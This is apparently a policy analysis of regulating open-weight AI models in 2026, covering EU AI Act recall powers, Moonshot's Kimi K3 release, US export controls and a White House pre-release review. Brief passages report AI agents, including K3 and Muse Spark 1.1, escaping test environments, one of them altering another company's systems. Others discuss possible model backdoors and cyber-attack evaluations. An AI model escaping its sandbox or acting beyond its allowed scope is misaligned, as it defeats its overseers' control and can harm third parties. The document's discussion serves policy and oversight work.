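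The Commission may receive a developer's full case for releasing a model too late to question it before the release. Signatories must finish their general safety framework at least two weeks before they release a model, but the report on the model is due only by the release date. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report by that date and the full one up to 15 working days later. A company that published its weights on 1 March 2027 could deliver the full report on 22 March.

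### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, request changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply wherever the company is based, and a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

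Publishing a model's weights weakens the European Commission's other powers more than its power to evaluate the model. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, officials can ask for access to a model through a service or by other means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft rules also covered weights and hosting infrastructure. With an open-weight model, the Commission can download the weights and start testing without asking. It would still need the developer's help to find out how the model was trained.

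If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may hold talks with the developer first, and can make any resulting commitments binding.

### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning products built from models. Recalling a system means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 93 contains no guidance on how a developer should do any of this with a model whose weights are public.

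Suppose a foreign company publishes a model with systemic risk, and three months later the Commission finds that a retrained version can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Commission asks the company to recall the model, and the company agrees to cooperate.

| Where the copy is | What the recall could do |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Switch the model off |
| The developer's download page | Remove the weights and stop new downloads from there |
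| Copies that others have uploaded | Remove them if the platform agrees, though people can upload them again |
| Commercial hosts in the EU | Stop them if they agree or another law requires it |
| Private machines in the EU | Very little, unless the owners choose to delete their copies |
| Servers outside the EU | Very little, unless their operators cooperate |

The developer may have no legal right to stop others from using the model. Open-source licences usually give permanent permission, and the Commission's test for such a licence includes a guarantee that the developer won't use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. But a model with systemic risk gets no exemption for being open source, so its developer loses nothing under the Act by choosing a different licence. That licence could reserve the developer's right to withdraw permission if a regulator asks for a recall. This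 would give law-abiding companies a clear reason to stop using the model, but would not deter someone planning an attack.

Modified versions add another difficulty, because Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission could ask a company that had crossed the one-third limit to recall its version, but it would have no such power over a hobbyist who is not a provider, even though the hobbyist's version may be the most dangerous.

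So a recall would mostly affect people who use the model legitimately. It could still reduce harm by making the model harder to find and removing convenient hosted versions, especially if the Commission acted within days. The threat of a recall and a large fine might also make developers more careful before release.

### Whether the Commission can act before release

The power to restrict an open-weight model would be most useful before the developer publishes it. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But some duties might not apply yet, according to Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research or development before putting them on the market.

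The Commission's guidelines apply some duties before a model is released. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting when its main training run begins, and they require developers to notify the Commission in advance if they expect a model to cross the systemic-risk threshold. If the Commission learned that a company was about to publish a dangerous model, it could ask to see the evidence and press the company to wait, but whether it could legally force the company to do so is less certain.

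### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first known requests for information in August 2026. According to Huxiu, they concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list, so the recipients may have included Chinese or open-weight developers.

In September, after AI agents had broken out of their developers' test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have announced a restriction or recall of any open-weight or Chinese model, so nobody yet knows how it would carry one out.

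The EU has also amended the Act through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears to have left the open-source exemption and the recall power unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text from July 2026 marks amended passages and shows none in Articles 53 or 93.

### Too heavy or too easy to escape

A small European developer could reasonably complain that the Act requires too much. If it trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, it needs expert evaluators, strong security and a detailed risk assessment, even if larger companies have much more capable models. It also has to prove that its model should be an exception. Under the code, small companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but they must still do the underlying work. Below the threshold, open developers can skip some documents but must still produce the copyright policy and data summary,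 which may be harder.

The opposite complaint is that developers can avoid the upper tier too easily. One way is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. The Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, but not the compute used to train the model that produced the data. Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers from a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its own model on them. Its total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, although its model may have picked up many of the larger model's abilities.

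The Commission could still designate the smaller model as having systemic risk, but the upper-tier duties would begin only when it notified the developer. If the weights were already public, the developer would be assessing the risks of a release it could no longer reverse. To prevent this, the Commission would have to identify unusually capable models before their release. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October critics were attacking both the pace of enforcement and its resources.

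A foreign developer may also be able to avoid all duties under the Act by releasing a model outside the EU and clearly ruling out its use in the EU. The European Commission then treats whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider, so a European start-up could become responsible for the systemic risks of a model it did not train. People in Europe might still find and download the weights despite the exclusion.

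## Kimi K3 and models published abroad

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 through its online service and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. It met the deadline. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face along with a technical report and some of its training software. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026).

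Moonshot did not need permission from American or European officials to publish K3, and anyone in the United States could download it at once. Since then, US officials have considered banning Chinese models, punishing the companies that make them, and cutting off access to the chips and American models they believe Moonshot used. By December 2026 they had tightened the limits on chips but had not restricted K3 itself.

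### How close K3 came to American models

On many general tests, K3 came just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two of the best closed models at the time, but it was further behind in cybersecurity. The British and American testing bodies examined K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's service and published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights.

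*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, which the strongest closed models reached in 20 of 41 cases on average. On the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had also used for GLM-5.2, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

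The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Their simulated network had no defenders, so most real ones would be harder to attack. The comparison with American models may understate how useful K3 is to an attacker, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. K3's own safeguards were left on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

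Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in Tech Policy Press that cybersecurity researchers also saw K3 escape from its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's systems. His account is brief and second-hand. A closed model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, did worse when it escaped a test in a similar way and altered another company's systems. The K3 incident is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models behave worse than closed ones.

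### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between means of access to avoid detection. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

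The dates limit how much distillation could explain. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, five weeks before K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last part of K3's training. That part may still matter a lot, because developers often leave the training that most improves coding and reasoning until the end.

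For oversight, whether K3 was safe to publish is a separate question from how Moonshot made it. A model distilled from Fable 5 is no more dangerous than an equally capable one that Moonshot built unaided. Distillation matters more for predicting how soon the next such model will arrive.

### What export law can reach

The US government has far more power over a closed American model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to the Harvard Law Review, the department imposed the requirement by letter, and it is still unsettled whether answering a foreign user's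 prompt counts as an export.

A similar letter to Moonshot would have achieved little. Export law mainly governs what leaves the United States, and K3 came in from China. The usual exemption for published information also applied once Moonshot had published the weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule would not have changed this. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed most of that rule, including its export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

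Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". For a Chinese developer, the likely chokepoints are advanced chips, rented computing power and access to closed American models, because American companies supply all three. Controls on them affect what the developer can build next, but not the models it has already published.

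### Bans, sanctions and conditions for market access

The table compares the main measures that officials and others have proposed.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it could stop | What it leaves untouched | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | US companies | Most commercial use in the United States | Use abroad and secret use | Considered, not adopted |
| Sanctions on the developer | People who supply or do business with it | Supplies and payments | Free copies of its models | Threatened, not imposed on Moonshot |
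| Duties on download sites and cloud hosts | Hosting companies under US law | Convenient access | Foreign hosts and existing copies | Considered, not adopted |
| Conditions for access to the US market | Developers that want American customers | Sale of untested models | Developers that can do without those customers | Proposed, with no standards to apply |
| Limits on chips | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | Some training of future models | Published models and chips already in China | In force, tightened in November |
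| Action against distillation | Users of closed American models | Some copying into future models | Published models and independent research | Mostly companies' own defences |

The idea of a ban predates K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the rules, but K3 revived the idea.

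By November 2026 the administration was discussing a milder plan, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of those companies. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, which keep the data separate.

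Officials fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and that the models may contain hidden backdoors. A ban on use would reduce both risks, and a disclosure rule might reduce them less. Neither would do much about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a company such as Airbnb, which answers questions about holiday bookings, does not pose those threats. A ban would also hurt researchers if it covered them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

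Sanctions would apply to the developer. One option is to add it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying listed companies with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

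The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, and someone who downloads K3 from Hugging Face sends Moonshot nothing. Axios's report that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models therefore seems too strong for open-weight models. A listing would hurt Moonshot mainly by making chips and software harder to get, though it might also deter cautious American customers.

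Financial sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions would stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's service, but a court might have to decide whether using the free model weights counts as doing business with the company. If the government punished Moonshot for distillation, other companies would avoid distillation or hide it better, but they would have no new reason to test their models before publishing them.

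A condition for access to the US market could provide that reason. MacCarthy wants all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, to meet American safety requirements before anyone can offer them in the United States. Bessent has also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios points out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models either. The government's voluntary review of frontier models does not make up for the missing standards, because it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

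Such a condition would also put less pressure on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A closed developer shut out of the United States loses paying customers. Moonshot would lose its American subscribers too, but it earns little or nothing from many of the people who run K3 outside its own service. The EU's AI Act already contains such a condition, but a developer can avoid it by clearly excluding the EU from the release.

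### What hosts could be made to do

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Researchers have no reliable way to prove that a large model contains no backdoor, so few hosts could honestly have given that guarantee, and the order would have worked much like a ban for cautious companies.

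Download sites and companies that run K3 for their customers could comply with such a duty by no longer offering the model. Companies that rent out servers would find it harder to comply, because they often don't know which models their customers are running. To find out, they would have to inspect customers' servers, which would also intrude on customers who don't use K3.

Hosts would also have difficulty recognising a banned model. They can easily block exact copies of a file by comparing digital fingerprints, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. To catch modified versions of K3, they would need to compare the models' structure or behaviour, and would sometimes get it wrong.

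A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about a fiftieth of K3, so hosts matter more for K3 than for a smaller model. A duty on hosts would be much less effective for a small model such as gpt-oss-20b.

Officials also had 11 days' warning between K3's launch and the publication of its weights. In that time, a government with the necessary powers could have ordered American sites not to host the weights. Moonshot could still have published them on a Chinese site, where Americans could have downloaded them. But fewer would have done so, and American cloud companies would not have built services around the model.

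### Chips and distillation

The strongest action by December was a new Commerce Department rule that, on 19 November, closed much of a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Under the earlier rules, a seller could not ship the chips to China, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy them and let a Chinese company use them remotely.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia,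 Singapore and Thailand. Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand.

The rule treats computing power as significant above 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used older chip, scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

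A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power in one data centre to fine-tune a large model or train a moderately sized one. It can also rent from several data centres if their operators do not link the rentals to the same company. But it would struggle to train a frontier model across several data centres, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Later in November, the department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. One was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a risk that the companies would divert chips but did not say any had done so. Alibaba can still publish new versions of Qwen, and Americans can still use them.

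Chip limits could make future Chinese models weaker or delay their release, but they treat companies the same whether or not they test their models carefully. They may also encourage open release. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. A developer with too little capacity has more reason to publish its weights, since other companies can then supply the computing power the model needs to spread.

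Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to determine who leads when open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. That is a fair criticism of controls meant to preserve American leadership. But a delay may be enough if the aim is only to give hospitals and software companies a few more months to fix weaknesses.

Action against distillation could also gain time. So far it has come mostly from the companies whose models are being copied. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in response to what it described as industrial-scale distillation attempts. People had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning, but the restriction also takes a useful feature away from honest customers.

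Legal action would be harder to target. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer says his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models worry that this view could lead to restrictions on models that companies developed independently. The worry is reasonable because a model's weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. Developers can also train on closed models' answers unintentionally, because people have posted so many of them online. And once a distilled model is public, other developers can distil from it without encountering Anthropic's defences.

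### Whether a ban binds only the law-abiding

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* notes that 25 companies made a similar argument in a July letter, as Anthropic had in June about the order against its own models.

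MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that some people still do, such as copyright infringement. To use a banned model, people would have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push use of the model into hiding and make it unattractive to ordinary users.

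MacCarthy is clearly right about ordinary firms. A company like Airbnb would not risk prosecution to save money on customer service. Peng might answer that these firms were never the problem, but that assumes the only danger is deliberate misuse. If K3 can escape from a test environment, it could also cause an accident at a company that meant no harm, and a ban would prevent some of these accidents. But a ban would also make companies pay more for other models, and some would no longer be able to run a strong model on their own machines. The case for a ban is therefore stronger if the model has failed a safety test than if the only objection is that it is Chinese.

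A ban enforced by hosts would hinder small-time criminals more than organised gangs. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to break into a weak, undefended test network. This suggests that an attacker would need about ten tries against even a network like that, and each try could use up to 100 million tokens. A small-time criminal would probably need a commercial host for this, and the host might notice, so a ban would make attacks more expensive and reduce the number who succeed. An organised gang could rent servers abroad or use a stolen account, and once it had a copy of K3, nobody could take it away. MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak here because people can copy weights without limit. Copyright infringement is a closer comparison, because enforcement has made pirated films less convenient to get, but people determined to find one usually can.

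An American ban would hardly affect hostile states. They can download the weights from a server outside the United States and run them on their own computers, and K3's original developer is in China. K3 probably adds little for the few states that can build strong models themselves. It probably adds more for other states, and no American rule about hosts or users would prevent them from having it.

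So a ban enforced through hosts would work best against careless companies and unskilled criminals. That would help, especially if most attempted attacks come from unskilled people. But it is a poor defence against the worst uses of a very dangerous model, which would require only one capable group with a copy. MacCarthy accepts that the main difficulty is companies and servers beyond the reach of American law, and thinks the United States should address it by cooperating with China.

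### How China governs its own open releases

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The rules concern the service more than the model's weights and do not require a company to show that foreigners could not misuse a model it publishes.

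Officials have also promoted open releases. The Beijing Municipal Government advertised K3 in English two days after its launch, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

But other officials were considering limits. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* relays a Reuters report from July that the Ministry of Commerce had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered open-weight and closed models, including some not yet released. Officials had not made a decision, and the limits might have applied only to future models. A Financial Times report, summarised in Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, adds that regulators were considering export controls on model weights and training data.

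Quartz (2026) reports that a group of Chinese legal scholars had already proposed a system of limits with three levels. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, while officials would check the security of more capable tools. The most powerful models would stay in China or remain unreleased. Nobody can keep published weights inside one country, so the top level would end open release for those models.

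Beijing does not appear to have adopted any of these limits. Moonshot published K3's weights after the discussions began, then published K3.1 Pro's in November.

If China did adopt them, it could stop a Chinese company before it publishes a model, which the United States can't do. Its motives would be different, since the reports describe an effort to protect strategic technology more than to prevent misuse. Companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models would no longer get the newest ones and would probably have to pay more for closed models.

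### What the US-China talks have covered

MacCarthy hoped that talks between the two governments, due to begin in September, would cover dangerous models. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres, and MacCarthy thinks they could also cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Cooperation over K3 may be harder, because scam centres are illegal in both countries while the city of Beijing is proud of K3.

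Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

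Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders agreed less about rules for AI in general. Trump rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

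None of the commitments reported so far appears to deal specifically with open-weight models. The exchange on testing is the most relevant, because it concerns the period before release. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. If Chinese developers gave foreign testers fuller access a month or two before publishing weights, the testers could try removing the safeguards and report what they found while the developer could still change its plans. The alert channel could help after publication. If criminals used a modified copy of K3 to attack hospitals, each government could warn the other's hospitals what to look for.

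## The 2026 White House review and its exclusion of open weights

While US officials were debating what to do about Kimi K3, they were also setting up a voluntary federal review of new American models. Developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The review's rules are secret, but people briefed on it say it excludes open-weight models.

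### The June executive order

In May 2026 the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting all new AI models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to each model but not the power to block it, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines in the United States.

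President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. PBS reports that he told journalists he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to test AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

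In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models. Developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners would use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could start its review as early as 1 September.

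The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. It doesn't otherwise distinguish between open and closed models, so its text didn't prevent an open-weight developer from using the review, and the framework introduced the exclusion later.

The classified tests cover only cyber abilities. At least under the order's definition, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

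Other parts of the order would help defend against attackers regardless of the kind of model they used. The order required officials to improve the defences of government networks, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. For open-weight models that are already public, these measures are probably more useful than the review.

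### What backs a voluntary review

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that officials lifted the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable four days later. Kahn argues that the government was in effect running a licensing system for frontier models while denying it, and making up the rules as it went along.

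This episode helps explain why a developer might cooperate with a review it has no legal duty to join. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University writes in Tech Policy Press that the framework is "voluntary in name only" because the government could use export controls against a company that refuses.

The threat is weaker against an open-weight developer. Because export rules exempt published information, the Commerce Department would have to act before the weights were public. It would also have to explain why the exemption did not apply to a company that was about to publish, and it might face a First Amendment challenge.

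The restrictions also made open models more attractive to customers by showing that the government could have a closed model switched off, which it could not do with an open one. Kahn writes that businesses saw the danger of relying on an American closed model for anything essential, and that many more of them were talking about open-source alternatives. The most capable of these were Chinese.

### The July letter

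Kimi K3's launch on 16 July, and reports that officials might restrict Chinese models, prompted Nvidia to organise an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, while Anthropic did not sign.

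The signatories asked the government to:

- give start-ups and researchers better access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting distillation in general

The signatories argued that open models increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. Many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and several others, such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, sell access to the models.

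The letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more problems when they can examine a model. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, since those models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

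The signatories favoured protections against "real and demonstrated harms". This makes sense for a closed model, which its developer can correct after a harm is demonstrated. For an open-weight model, the demonstration may come too late, unless a test before release counts as a demonstration. The letter praises evaluation and red-teaming but doesn't mention compulsory tests, so a company could have signed it and still supported compulsory tests.

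### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's absence led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks that open weights may make this worse, but that stopping American businesses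 from using open-weight models would not help, because they are unlikely to be the attackers.

He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and thought the testing would eventually have to include China.

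Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as an example. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw, though many organisations install fixes slowly.

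The first two measures would probably weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the suspicion about its motives is understandable. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too. But Amodei does not explain in his statement what should happen to a model that fails, which matters more to open-weight developers than the test itself.

Two days later, the journalist Mike Masnick published a hostile response on the technology site Techdirt. The headline of his article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Masnick argues that distillation is a form of learning and that calling it theft is nonsense. He compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on, and warns that restrictions would lead people to build the next generation of software on foreign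 models.

The headline's charge also applies to mandatory testing. The government could forbid the release of any model that scores too high on a hacking test. The best coding models will tend to score highest, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A closed developer could add filters and monitoring and argue that its model is safe enough to offer. An open-weight developer could not rely on these, so it could publish its weaker models but not the ones that compete with closed models. The rule would therefore ban the most useful open-weight models, though not open weights as a category.

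How many open-weight models a test would exclude depends on the limit it sets. An open-weight model can pass a strict test, as gpt-oss did with OpenAI's worst-case test in 2025. But if the limit stays fixed while models improve, it will eventually exclude every open-weight model near the frontier. A supporter of testing could argue that such models should stay closed until defences improve. That position is defensible, but its supporters should acknowledge that it bans some open-weight models.

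### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but declined to reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies the next day and said they would not publish it. Most of what is known comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them and spoke to journalists anonymously.

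Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people who said the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

A participating company stores the model for up to 30 days in a high-security environment where its own employees have limited access, and it keeps detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which shows officials what the public will get but leaves the developer less time to change it.

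Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, give a similar account of the exclusion. The three reports may share some sources, but they are also consistent with the administration's known support for open models. Mitchell adds that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the review.

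MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The timing fits this account, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, where open-source models came up. This evidence does not prove that Nvidia's lobbying was decisive.

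Every new model is closed before its release, so whether a model under review counts as "open" under this definition depends only on what its developer plans to do with the weights. If the review were compulsory, a company could avoid it by announcing plans to publish the weights, then delay publication while offering the model through its own service. A rule based on the model's abilities would prevent this, because those abilities don't depend on the company's plans.

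It is unclear whether the exclusion helps open-weight developers. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days and the cost of a secure review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model. Without a review, the government and its trusted partners may get no early access to an American open-weight model, even though they could not have it withdrawn later.

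The exclusion matters less for Chinese models, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios, calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and says it was never suited to Kimi K3. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

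The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The Semafor article, *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, also reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

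Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepts that the government may need to keep the tests themselves secret but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because publishing the hacking tasks could help developers train their models to pass, while publishing the definition of a covered model would let an open-weight company find out whether the review applies to it.

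### The case for testing Muse Spark twice

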